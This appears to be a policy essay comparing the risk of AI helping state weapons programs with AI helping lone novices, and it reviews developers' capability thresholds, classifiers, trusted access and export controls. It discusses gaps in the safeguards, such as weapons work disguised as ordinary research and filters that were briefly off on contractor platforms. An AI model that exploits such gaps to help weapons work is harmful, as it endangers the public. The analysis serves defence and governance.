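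Google announced in May 2026 that a major cybercrime group had used AI to find a previously unknown software flaw, according to The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026). That case also did not involve a weapons program.

Governments may know more than they have published. Anthropic says it shared information about the Yemeni group with public- and private-sector partners. It also says that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered this sort of weapons work from recovered hardware and public sources. Investigators can learn who made a rocket's parts by examining its wreckage, but not what its engineers asked a chatbot after a failed test. They depend on AI companies for that information, and as Gounder notes, no American law required Anthropic to publish what it found.

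## Does helping a few capable programs add more risk than helping many novices?

Nobody can count the weapons programs that use AI, so any comparison with novices must rely on models and arguments about what states and terrorists want. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting in Washington where more than 50 experts discussed both dangers. They distinguished diffusion, in which AI spreads dangerous abilities to more people, from amplification, in which it lets sophisticated actors do more. They expected that if AI increases biological risk, it would do so in both ways at once, but they didn't settle which would add more.

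### A chain of steps

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson asked whether a few powerful actors or many weak ones pose the greater biological risk. Nelson later wrote the article with Hersman that complains about the focus on lone attackers. Sandberg and Nelson treated an attack as a chain of steps running from an actor's intention to a biological event. An actor who fails at any step causes no event. For a group of n similar actors, the expected number of events is

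n × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

where N is the number of steps and each p is the chance of passing one of them. Adding up the results for every class of actor gives the total.

Sandberg and Nelson assumed that actors' power follows a power law, with many weak actors and few very powerful ones. They also assumed that an actor's chance of passing a step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, much like the one Wiblin described. They found that if a biological event happened, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, even though such actors are rare.

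As an attack requires more steps, the chance of completing all of them falls much faster for weak actors than for strong ones. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing any step, and ten strong actors each have a 90% chance. If an attack takes one step, about 1,000 weak actors and nine strong ones succeed on average. With three steps, about ten weak actors and seven strong ones succeed, and with five, about 0.1 weak actors and six strong ones do. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that weak actors quickly overtake strong ones as the number of steps falls.

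So AI that does a whole step for the user should help novices most. In this example, cutting the chain from four steps to three adds nine successes among the weak actors and fewer than one among the strong. If AI only gives advice, the user still has to complete the step. In the published misuse cases, AI took over programming and paperwork but not laboratory work.

Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most, which is close to the idea of a binding constraint. Doubling the chance of passing any step doubles the overall chance of success, but a chance that is already 90% can't be doubled, so the hardest step has the most room for improvement.

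Their main result is about who would probably be behind an event. Finding whose chances AI would raise most takes a further calculation.

### A thousand novices and five programs

The table uses invented numbers for an attack with three unnamed steps. AI helps only with the first.

| | 1,000 novices | 5 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of passing the three steps | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 |
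| Expected successes without AI | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Chance of passing the first step with AI | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Expected successes with AI | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Successes that AI adds | 0.09 | 0.3 |

AI makes each novice ten times as likely to pass the first step and each program only twice as likely. The programs still account for more than three times as many extra successes, because they started with a much better chance. If AI multiplies the chance of passing one step by r, the expected number of successes rises by its old value times (r − 1), which is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 for the novices and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for the programs.

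If only one program in twenty would use its weapon, the programs' 0.3 added successes lead to 0.015 added attacks. That is a sixth of the novices' 0.09, so helping the novices now adds more risk. The two additions are equal when 30% of programs would use their weapons. This comparison assumes that every novice who succeeds goes on to attack, which is reasonable for someone who has taken so much trouble alone.

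The starting chances matter just as much, and experts disagree widely about them. Abi Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, gives two estimates of how many people in American universities could already misuse the genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND puts the number at 6,000 to 10,000, and the biosecurity researcher Michael Montague at 40 to 70. These estimates differ by about a hundredfold, and if AI multiplies everyone's chances by the same factor, estimates of the risk it adds will differ by as much.

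Nobody has measured the chances in the formula for novices or for programs. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) judged the evidence on the subject immature overall. Fixed chances also describe people crudely, because an attacker can drop a hard plan for an easier one. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, questioned how an official 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment modelled terrorists' behaviour.

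### Would a program use its weapon?

States have more to lose than terrorists do, because a victim can locate a government and retaliate against it. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and the Kurds, but it did not use its biological munitions in 1991, when it faced a much stronger coalition. Fear of retaliation may explain the difference, though Iraq may also have doubted that the munitions would work.

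Biological weapons are also hard for an army to use. Olvera points out that nobody can time or aim a virus, and that a government could hardly vaccinate its own people beforehand without revealing its plans. Mauroni asks why Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would want AI to develop a novel biological weapon when older ones would do, and is equally sceptical about loners. But a struggling program would probably be trying to make one of the older weapons, so the worry about troubleshooting remains.

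Deterrence also depends on the victim knowing whom to blame. Bajema and Zarka report that states have moved away from Cold War ideas of using biological weapons on the battlefield and towards covert, targeted or deniable attacks. Such an attack would usually do less harm than a large one, but a government might be more willing to risk it.

Retaliation is much less of a threat to a terrorist group, especially one like Aum, whose leader expected the world to end. Aum attacked repeatedly with whatever it had. In the worked example, suppose one of the five programs belongs to such a group and is certain to attack, while each of the other four has a one-in-twenty chance of doing so. The five programs then add 0.072, not far below the novices' 0.09. With two such groups, they add 0.129. So the comparison can depend on whether one or two well-funded groups want to kill indiscriminately.

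Such groups are rare, and Mauroni challenges people who warn about them to name one. The Islamic State is the most obvious candidate of recent years. It seized much of Syria and Iraq in 2014 and used chlorine bombs dozens of times, but gained little from them. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes its devices as relatively crude. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against an earlier chlorine campaign by al-Qaeda in Iraq, recalled that the explosions killed people but the chlorine didn't.

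A program can also do harm without deciding to attack. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes more than 80% of the catastrophic risk from state biological programs to accidental or unauthorised release. By its own description, the post's figures rest largely on "vibes and heuristics". If they are roughly right, deliberate use accounts for less than a fifth of the risk, so including these releases raises the programs' figure in the worked example from 0.015 to more than 0.075. Deterrence does not prevent accidents, and a program that succeeds with AI's help has something dangerous to release.

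### The case for worrying more about programs

There may be far fewer dangerous novices than the size of the population suggests. Righetti assumed that in any year about 0.3 in a million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try to make a virus for an attack, compared with 0.03 in a million people with science or engineering degrees and 0.01 in a million of everyone else. Multiplying these rates by the size of each group (150,000, 20 million and 200 million) gives fewer than three people a year. He doubled the rates for the two less specialised groups to allow for AI, which brings the total to about five.

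These rates are guesses, but they suggest that a thousand determined novices is probably too high an estimate. They imply that about as many people would attempt such an attack alone in a given year as there are suspected state programs, and CNAS lists four of those. Most of these people would have little or no laboratory training. Several experts told Bajema and Zarka that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers.

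Programs can also keep trying for longer. A lone attacker may run out of money, lose interest or get arrested after a failure, while Iraq and Libya paid people to continue for years. Advice on failed attempts is therefore more valuable to a program, which can use it in later attempts.

AI might also lead more states to start weapons programs. In the worked example, each program has a 12% chance of success once it has AI, so one extra program adds 0.12 expected successes, more than AI adds through all thousand novices. The Libyan official who turned down Khan's first offer for lack of people might have accepted if he had believed, rightly or wrongly, that AI could make up for the shortage.

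There is little evidence either way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point about beginners. It suggests that the mere perception that chatbots lower barriers could draw in groups that had thought biological weapons were out of reach. However, the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed widely believed that AI doesn't change most actors' reasons for wanting or not wanting such weapons. States usually start weapons programs because of rivals, wars or ambitious leaders, and cheaper technical advice matters little by comparison.

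### The case for worrying more about novices

A program often has other ways to get help, which reduces the uplift from AI. Suppose each program in the worked example could hire a specialist who raised its chance of passing the first step from 0.3 to 0.5. AI would then raise that chance only from 0.5 to 0.6, and the amount it adds through the programs would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, about the same as through the novices. A lone novice usually can't hire anyone. This argument is weaker for programs whose secrecy keeps specialists away. Aum, for example, failed to recruit a Russian engineer.

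Bad organisation may also reduce the benefit of AI help. The worked example treats the steps as independent, but one frightening leader can make every step less likely to succeed. If a well-run program has a 0.8 chance at each of three steps and a badly run one has a 0.2 chance at each, their overall chances of success are 51% and just under 1%. If AI then adds 0.1 to the first step in both, the well-run program gains 6.4 percentage points and the badly run one gains 0.4. Most of the benefit goes to the program already doing well, which fits Kemp's account of centrifuge programs better than the idea of AI rescuing a failing one.

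The same reasoning makes novices look more dangerous than their average suggests. Suppose one of the thousand is gifted at practical work and has a 0.5 chance of succeeding at each step. That person hardly changes the group's averages, but has a 12.5% chance of overall success, which is over ten times the expected total for the whole group without AI. The Norwegian bomb-maker may have been such a person. AI could therefore raise the risk from novices by helping only a few unusually able people among many would-be attackers.

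How many people would try also depends on why attacks have been so rare. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technical limits. On that view, many people and groups would cause a catastrophe if they had the means, and AI could make the means widely available. The post therefore assigns most of the risk of the very worst catastrophes to non-state actors.

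Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, gives more weight to motive. The 2001 anthrax letters are the only bioterrorist attack to have killed anyone since the 1980s, and she argues that attackers who weigh costs and benefits nearly always prefer a gun, a bomb or a cyberattack. AI makes those easier too, so it gives attackers little reason to switch. Her argument is convincing for people with a political aim but applies less well to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, whoever they are. Righetti's low rates are already based on the assumption that such people are extremely rare.

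Severity could outweigh all these differences in numbers. Righetti estimated that if AI gave novices the laboratory and planning help in his scenario, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. AI help for programs would add the same 12,000 expected deaths if it caused twelve extra attacks a year that each killed 1,000 people, or if it made an event that killed a million people 1.2 percentage points more likely every year.

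The estimate of 14,000 has a range of 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five highly rated forecasters who reviewed the work gave a median of 8,000. The scenario assumes that AI will coach novices in the laboratory much better than mid-2025 models did in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Nobody has published comparable estimates for weapons programs.

A longer record of attacks also suggests that the worst events matter most. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) draws on studies in which chemical and biological attacks became about three times rarer with each tenfold rise in deaths. If that holds, attacks ten times as deadly account for about three times as many expected deaths, and a few extreme attacks make up most of the total. The paper calls this approach "naive" because it extends the pattern to attacks far larger than any on record. The pattern alone also doesn't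 show whether helping capable programs or helping novices adds more risk, since it gives most weight to whichever group could cause the largest disaster.

### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

For nuclear weapons, helping capable programs adds more risk, because novices have almost no chance of obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium. Helping even many novices therefore adds almost no risk. AI may not add much risk by helping programs either. Bajema and Zarka conclude that it doesn't significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear program, because it can't produce the material or replace hands-on experience.

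A small effect could still matter a great deal because so few countries try to build nuclear weapons. Only three of the later projects in Hymans's count had succeeded by 2012, so if AI had turned one failure into a success, there would have been a fourth new nuclear state.

A nuclear weapon adds risk even if the state that owns it would probably never use it, because having it changes how other governments behave. If Iraq had owned one when it invaded Kuwait, the countries that drove it out might have hesitated.

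Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so the harm depends heavily on how much an attacker can make and deliver, which takes money and staff. Iraq killed thousands of people at Halabja, while Aum killed 13 on the Tokyo subway, and a lone novice would probably kill fewer. But a competent state program needs AI less because its older methods already work. AI would probably make the most difference to a group like Aum, which couldn't scale up.

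Tests of whether AI can help someone start a pandemic measure little of this danger. Hersman and Nelson want separate tests for chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread, because each involves different technical steps. They also warn that someone who explores a chemical attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological one.

Biological agents that don't spread between people, such as anthrax, resemble chemical weapons in that an attacker needs a large amount to kill many people, which again favours programs over novices. But AI may help programs least at the late stage of turning an agent into a weapon. Bajema and Zarka note that this stage has few peaceful uses, so AI has little relevant data to learn from.

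The argument that helping many novices adds more risk is much stronger for viruses that spread between people. Such a virus multiplies as it spreads, so it doesn't have to be mass-produced, and one person's success could in principle kill as many people as a state's. States also have more reason to avoid these viruses because an epidemic could reach their own population, though the Soviet Union still developed smallpox as a weapon.

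Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, rejects the argument for novices even here. He argues that one step towards a global catastrophe is so much harder than the others that only a well-resourced actor who means to do harm could complete it, and that AI doesn't make that step easier. This strengthens Sandberg and Nelson's conclusion that a powerful actor was the more likely culprit, although Montague says they blame mainly weak actors and presents his argument as a correction.

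Montague considers new organisms that could have global effects. Even if he is right about those, a novice might cause a smaller epidemic with a known virus, and Righetti's model includes epidemics that kill 100,000 people. Whether novices or programs add more risk from known viruses depends mainly on how many novices AI can help complete the laboratory work, and on whether any well-funded group wants to cause an epidemic.

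## What do AI developers and governments do about skilled teams?

Nobody has measured whether AI adds more risk through novices or through weapons programs, but AI companies still have to decide whom to guard against. Several do this by setting thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company strengthens its protections. A threshold's wording determines which users the company has in mind when it tests a model. Anthropic's thresholds are especially useful to follow because the company has described skilled teams in three different ways since March 2025.

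### Three wordings in fourteen months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) introduced a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)" to develop weapons. Anthropic's examples of such help were designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes, and dramatically reducing technical barriers. A lower threshold covered help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a bachelor's degree in science.

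The state-program threshold fits the claim about struggling programs better than anything that has replaced it. It would have covered a state that kept failing to make a known weapon, because an AI that explained the failures would speed up an existing process. It also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. But it applied only to states, which left out groups like Aum, and Anthropic hadn't yet worked out what protections the threshold would require.

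In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its security at the lower level to prevent model theft by sophisticated insiders and by employees whom a foreign state had compromised. According to the change log in the current version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that the danger at that level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a general weakness in the safeguards is more likely to cause this than a theft. This reasoning works for novices but not for a state program, which would need only one stolen copy.

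Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 had two weapons thresholds, now known as CB-1 and CB-2, both limited to chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covered helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 covered novel weapons, and gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of who might make them. Such teams could belong to terrorist groups as well as states. But CB-2 applied only to weapons capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, which excludes everything Aum, Iraq or Libya tried to make.

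Three months later Anthropic changed CB-2 again, to "better track the threat model of concern". A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace the rare human expertise that is the main barrier to making novel weapons. It must enable a well-resourced team to do the whole job, from design to use, without the world-leading specialist, one of a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example is a program with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top universities. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, so it doesn't become easier to pass as better models spread. The damage must now be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

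| Threshold | Whose work it covers | Does it cover a trained team stuck on a known weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | State programs with expert teams | Yes, if the team works for a state |
| CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | No |
| CB-2, February 2026 | Expert-backed teams and others making novel weapons | No |
| CB-2, May 2026 | Well-resourced teams that lack a world-leading specialist in novel weapons | No |

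A struggling program that is copying someone else's weapon therefore falls between the two current thresholds, because its staff are too skilled for CB-1 to apply and its weapon isn't new enough for CB-2.

Once Anthropic treats a model as having CB-1 abilities, its filters against weapons questions apply to experts as well as novices. The gap between CB-1 and CB-2 therefore affects testing and security more than it affects what a skilled team can ask. CB-1 tests measure whether a model could help a beginner make a weapon, and CB-2 tests measure whether it can do something new. Neither is designed to measure how many months a competent team would save on an old weapon.

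### Whom other companies have in mind

OpenAI (Preparedness Framework), Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework) and Meta (Frontier AI Framework) each published a similar policy in 2025.

| Company | Lower or only threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Novices with a basic relevant background making known threats | Experts making highly dangerous new threats, or AI doing the whole job itself |
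| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources causing severe harm | None |
| Meta (February 2025) | People of low or moderate skill making known weapons of medium impact | Highly skilled people making high-impact biological weapons, either equivalent to known ones or novel |

OpenAI's framework has much the same gap as Anthropic's, because it pairs novices with known threats and experts with new ones. Google DeepMind classifies attackers by resources instead of skill and doesn't require the weapon to be novel, so a moderately resourced program could count. Meta came closest to covering skilled teams, since it listed skilled people making the equivalent of known biological weapons as a separate danger. But its strictest category was for models that would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a program would eventually have succeeded anyway, a troubleshooting adviser might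 save it two years without meeting that standard.

Most of the extra protection so far has come from worry about novices. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, written after more than 100 experts met in California in April 2026, cites a finding that several leading companies had added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models might help novices. These restrictions also hinder experts, though the companies didn't choose them with experts in mind.

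### Mythos 5: below the threshold, with new restrictions anyway

Anthropic first applied the revised CB-2 threshold to a more capable model two weeks after the change took effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 9 June covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic decided the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

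The model was kept below the threshold mainly because it was weak at coming up with new ideas and had poor strategic judgement. It was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely went beyond it. That is reassuring about novel weapons but much less so about known ones, because a program copying an old weapon doesn't need new ideas. Chemists who tested the model rated its help as close to a specialist's in a few areas, including correcting known points of failure in written procedures. But Anthropic found the model poor at recovering from critical errors, an ability that a team needs in a troubleshooter.

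It is uncertain what Anthropic would have decided from these findings under its older wording, because it never applied that test to Mythos 5. In 2025, "substantially accelerating existing processes" in a state program would have been enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic expected that threshold to require security against theft by states, and in June 2026 it acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting at the model's biological abilities, for example by stealing it. The February wording would have been harder to meet in one respect, because it required a worse catastrophe. But the change from *helping* a team to *replacing* its missing expert left a great deal of useful help below the threshold.

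Anthropic still restricted the model. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters that also block advanced biological research, and planned to offer Mythos 5's biological abilities only to vetted users. It judged the remaining risk of catastrophe from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any earlier model.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that this outcome is odd, because a threshold can't be what guides the decision if a company adds protections whether or not a model crosses it. The essay accepts that companies need firm limits but proposes warning levels between them, based on which bottlenecks a model removes.

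### Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic was more confident in its September decision. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 again put the model below CB-2, because the model produced few new ideas, judged strategy and quantities badly, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The company kept the previous model's biology restrictions.

The relevant comparison for CB-2 is with a world-leading specialist, and no expert rated Mythos 5.1 that highly. Most struggling programs would settle for less expertise. Libya mainly lacked ordinary competent engineers, rather than one of the world's few hundred best scientists, and Aum had no experienced bacteriologist. Two of the chemists who tested the model thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it the lowest possible score. With so few testers, replacing one or two could change the result.

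These are also largely Anthropic's own judgements. METR tested the same model's ability to automate AI research and reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's, but Anthropic reported no similar outside assessment for CB-2. An independent assessor with access to the unpublished results could at least have checked whether the testers' comments supported the decision.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again concluded that it had not crossed CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new system card, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic describes the model as its most capable for life sciences research and limits access to organisations that have passed a check.

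### Why filters suit novices better than experts

The filters are smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check what users ask and what the model answers. A novice who wants a weapon has to ask about most of the project, which gives a classifier many chances to detect it. A trained team already knows most of it and needs help with the part that fails, and its question about that part may be the same one a vaccine company would ask.

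Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of how useful work can closely resemble harmful work. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, first isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs.

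A company can respond by blocking more questions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it redirected almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut redirected biology questions by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. Questions about professional virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so skilled scientists still couldn't use the public model for much of their work.

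Redirecting a question to a weaker model also does less to stop troubleshooting than it may seem to. By August the weaker model was Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable in biology than Fable 5. Opus 5 has its own filters against weapons work, but it answers questions that pass as ordinary science. On SecureBio's virology test, which is largely about troubleshooting, it scored about as well as Mythos 5. The restriction probably withholds more help from a team that wants to design something new than from one that wants to know why a standard method failed.

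Filters also protect only the traffic they run on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biology filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the company's models. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had checked them, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less skilled attackers covered by CB-1. Nobody has reported that a weapons program benefited. But for a state able to place an employee with a contractor, this would have been much easier than stealing a model.

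### What trusted access adds

A filter can't distinguish between two people who ask the same question, but a company may be able to if it finds out who they are. Under trusted access, a company gives sensitive abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. Anthropic's version for biologists, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives approved users more permissive safeguards. By default, Anthropic keeps their prompts to Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

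Checks on users can help separate legitimate scientists from weapons workers who ask similar questions. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 virologists ask a model similar questions, and two of them work for weapons programs. A filter that reads only the questions must either block the 998 legitimate scientists along with the two weapons workers or help them all. If checks on the users approve 900 of the 998 and reject one of the two, most of the research can go ahead and only one weapons worker gets access.

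The second weapons scientist in the example shows the main weakness of trusted access. A company can confirm that an applicant works at a real institute and has a real research project, but it can't easily confirm that the institute has no secret purpose. The applicant may not know of one either, as in the Soviet program. Rejecting every applicant from certain countries would stop more weapons scientists, but it would also shut out most of those countries' honest scientists. The honest scientists might then hide where they are, as the scientists in the September misuse cases apparently did, which would make real weapons work harder to notice.

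Anthropic says in *Expanding support for scientists* that it is working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life scientists. This should improve the checks on who gets access, because governments know things about institutes that companies don't. But it also gives one government a say in which of the world's biologists may use the best tools, and scientists in countries that distrust the US may look elsewhere.

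### What open-weight models take away

Most of these controls don't work on open-weight models, because the maker can't see the questions, ban the user or withdraw the model after finding a problem. A classifier that runs on the maker's servers doesn't come with the downloaded copy. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may protect against requests for details of specific weapons. It helps less with troubleshooting, which relies largely on the same knowledge that ordinary laboratories and factories use. A model without that knowledge would be of little use to honest scientists.

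Withholding the best closed models can still delay access to their capabilities. If open-weight models match them a year later, a novice who was planning something this year may have lost interest or been arrested by then. The delay helps less against a state program that has been failing for a decade, because the program can wait. It could still matter if it comes at the right moment. Iraq's rush to build one bomb in 1990 lasted only months, so an AI that became available the following year would have been too late.

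Getting good results from a model also requires scientific and AI expertise, which a leading state can supply more easily. Even open-weight models may therefore help struggling programs less than strong ones.

### Controlling exports of goods and of AI

Governments used export controls to slow weapons programs long before AI. Since 1985 the Australia Group, an informal group of governments formed after Iraq used chemical weapons, has coordinated controls on relevant chemicals, organisms and equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does the same for nuclear goods. These controls don't depend on knowing what a program has learned, because advice from an AI can't replace a machine that the program is unable to buy or build.

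If AI makes know-how easier to get, export controls could become more important, because programs whose staff can explain their failures will more often be held back by a lack of equipment or materials. But export controls have known limits. Iraq and Libya both bought a great deal through companies and middlemen. Much biological equipment is also too common in hospitals and breweries for governments to control strictly, and Kemp's work suggests that many states could make basic centrifuges themselves.

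In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to AI models themselves. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 &amp; Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June, three days after announcing them, to comply with a government directive. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reports that the government lifted the ban after some weeks but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. The concern was cybersecurity, not weapons programs. A government can thus cut off access to a closed model within days, which it could never do with a scientific paper. But the ban also stopped hospitals and software companies from using the models, along with anyone dangerous. Such a ban works only while the model is under its maker's control and in the government's own territory.

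### Inspectors and spies

Inspectors' powers depend on the type of weapon. Since 1997, the IAEA has been able to make agreements with countries that let it visit places they haven't declared, a reform that followed its failure to notice Iraq's nuclear program. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand an inspection of another at short notice, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and talks on a system for checking compliance collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Inspection is therefore weakest for biological programs, which AI seems most likely to help.

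AI could make inspections harder or easier. A program that needs fewer foreign advisers because it uses AI leaves fewer witnesses. But staff who describe their problems to a model put them in writing, and a saved conversation might show an inspector which steps the program could and could not carry out. Iraq's scientists hid papers at home, though, and a careful program would presumably delete its conversations.

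Intelligence agencies can investigate places that inspectors aren't allowed to enter. In October 2003 American and allied officials diverted the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Gaddafi announced that he was giving up his program. They found the ship because they had been watching Khan's network for years. An agency that watches purchases will find it harder to detect a program that has improved only its know-how. It might badly overestimate or underestimate the program's progress, as the CIA and others did with Iraq.

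AI companies can now tell governments about some of that know-how, as Anthropic did after the failed rocket test in Yemen. In the United States, such reporting is largely voluntary. A company that reports its users risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Gounder also finds gaps in the US rules on DNA orders and risky research.

### Deterring a program before it succeeds

Deterrence can aim to stop a state from building a weapon as well as from using one. Governments usually threaten the state with sanctions or an attack on the program's facilities, and offer to end its isolation if it gives up the program. Both the threat and the offer had some effect on Libya. Actual attacks have a worse record, as the Osirak raid suggests.

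All of this takes time. Suppose, for illustration, that foreign governments usually discover a secret program four years after it starts and need two more years of pressure to stop it. A program that needs eight years to succeed would be stopped two years before it finished. If AI shortened its work by three years, it would succeed a year before the pressure took effect. Speeding up a program that would have succeeded if left alone could therefore matter as much as rescuing one that would have failed. Governments could try to detect programs earlier, but having less time to act also makes it more tempting to attack on weak evidence.

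Groups like Aum are much harder to deter, and governments could not have bargained with Asahara by offering to lift sanctions, so stopping such groups is mostly police work.

### Disrupting expertise and integration

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks governments have paid too much attention to materials and equipment. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that they should also make it harder for a program to acquire expertise, keep it, and combine its specialists' work into a single weapon. She bases this on her account of why programs fail, which implies that anything that scatters teams or keeps them from talking will slow a program down.

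In the 1990s the United States, the European Union and Japan helped fund a centre in Moscow that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad. Outside pressure can also disrupt a program's work, as fear of the police did at Aum and inspections and sanctions did in Iraq.

Sabotage is a harsher method. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges in Iran while showing their operators normal readings. It did harm partly because the staff couldn't tell why their machines were failing. A good AI troubleshooter would make such sabotage harder to sustain, because it might suspect interference sooner than tired engineers who blamed themselves. But it would have to reason from the same false readings unless someone checked the machines directly.

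Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's strategy is to keep experienced specialists away from a weapons program and to disrupt its integration. AI weakens the first half more, because keeping specialists away achieves less if a model can supply some of what they know. A model does much less to get a divided organisation to work together, so disrupting integration should still be effective, but outsiders have few ways to do it deliberately. Saddam and Gaddafi did far more than any foreign government to disorganise their own programs, and a state with better managers may give outsiders few chances to interfere. Measures against a country's weapons scientists can also hurt its hospitals and universities, because those scientists often work there too.

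### Different rules for states and lone attackers

Anthropic's policy contains the most detailed proposal of 2026 for treating states and lone attackers differently, as a set of recommendations for the whole industry. At the level of AI ability it calls CB-1, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and should guard its models against opportunistic theft. At CB-2, a higher level, the protections should also hold against well-resourced and well-staffed attackers. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to withstand most operations by the leading cyber powers. At a still higher level of ability, the protections should hold against teams backed by top-tier states.

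These recommendations sensibly match the protection to the attacker, but they are not promises. Anthropic says it can't commit to them on its own, because a company that paused while others carried on might leave the world less safe. For CB-2, it commits only to protections at least as strong as those for CB-1, over a wider range of uses, and to advising governments about the most worrying threats. So even if a model crossed CB-2, Anthropic would not be obliged to secure it against theft by states. The company would prefer outside bodies to judge every leading developer's case, but no such body has that power yet.

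The recommendations also leave the gap for known weapons open, because they cover states only when the weapon is novel. The LessWrong essay's proposal to base warning levels on bottlenecks could close it. A company could then test whether a model removes a particular obstacle for a trained team, even if the weapon is already known. The company would first have to know which obstacle limits such teams, and historians still disagree about that for Aum and Iraq, even though they could question the programs' own staff. The separate tests that Hersman and Nelson suggest for different kinds of weapon would help a little, because the obstacles differ more between chemical and biological programs than among chemical programs.

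In practice, some measures affect only one kind of attacker, regardless of whom the rules cover. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA can stop a novice who has to buy it from a company, but a state can buy the machines to make its own. Weapons inspectors visit governments, so they don't reach a novice working at home. Of the measures in use, only the protections on AI models apply to both novices and states, and companies have designed them mainly to stop novices.
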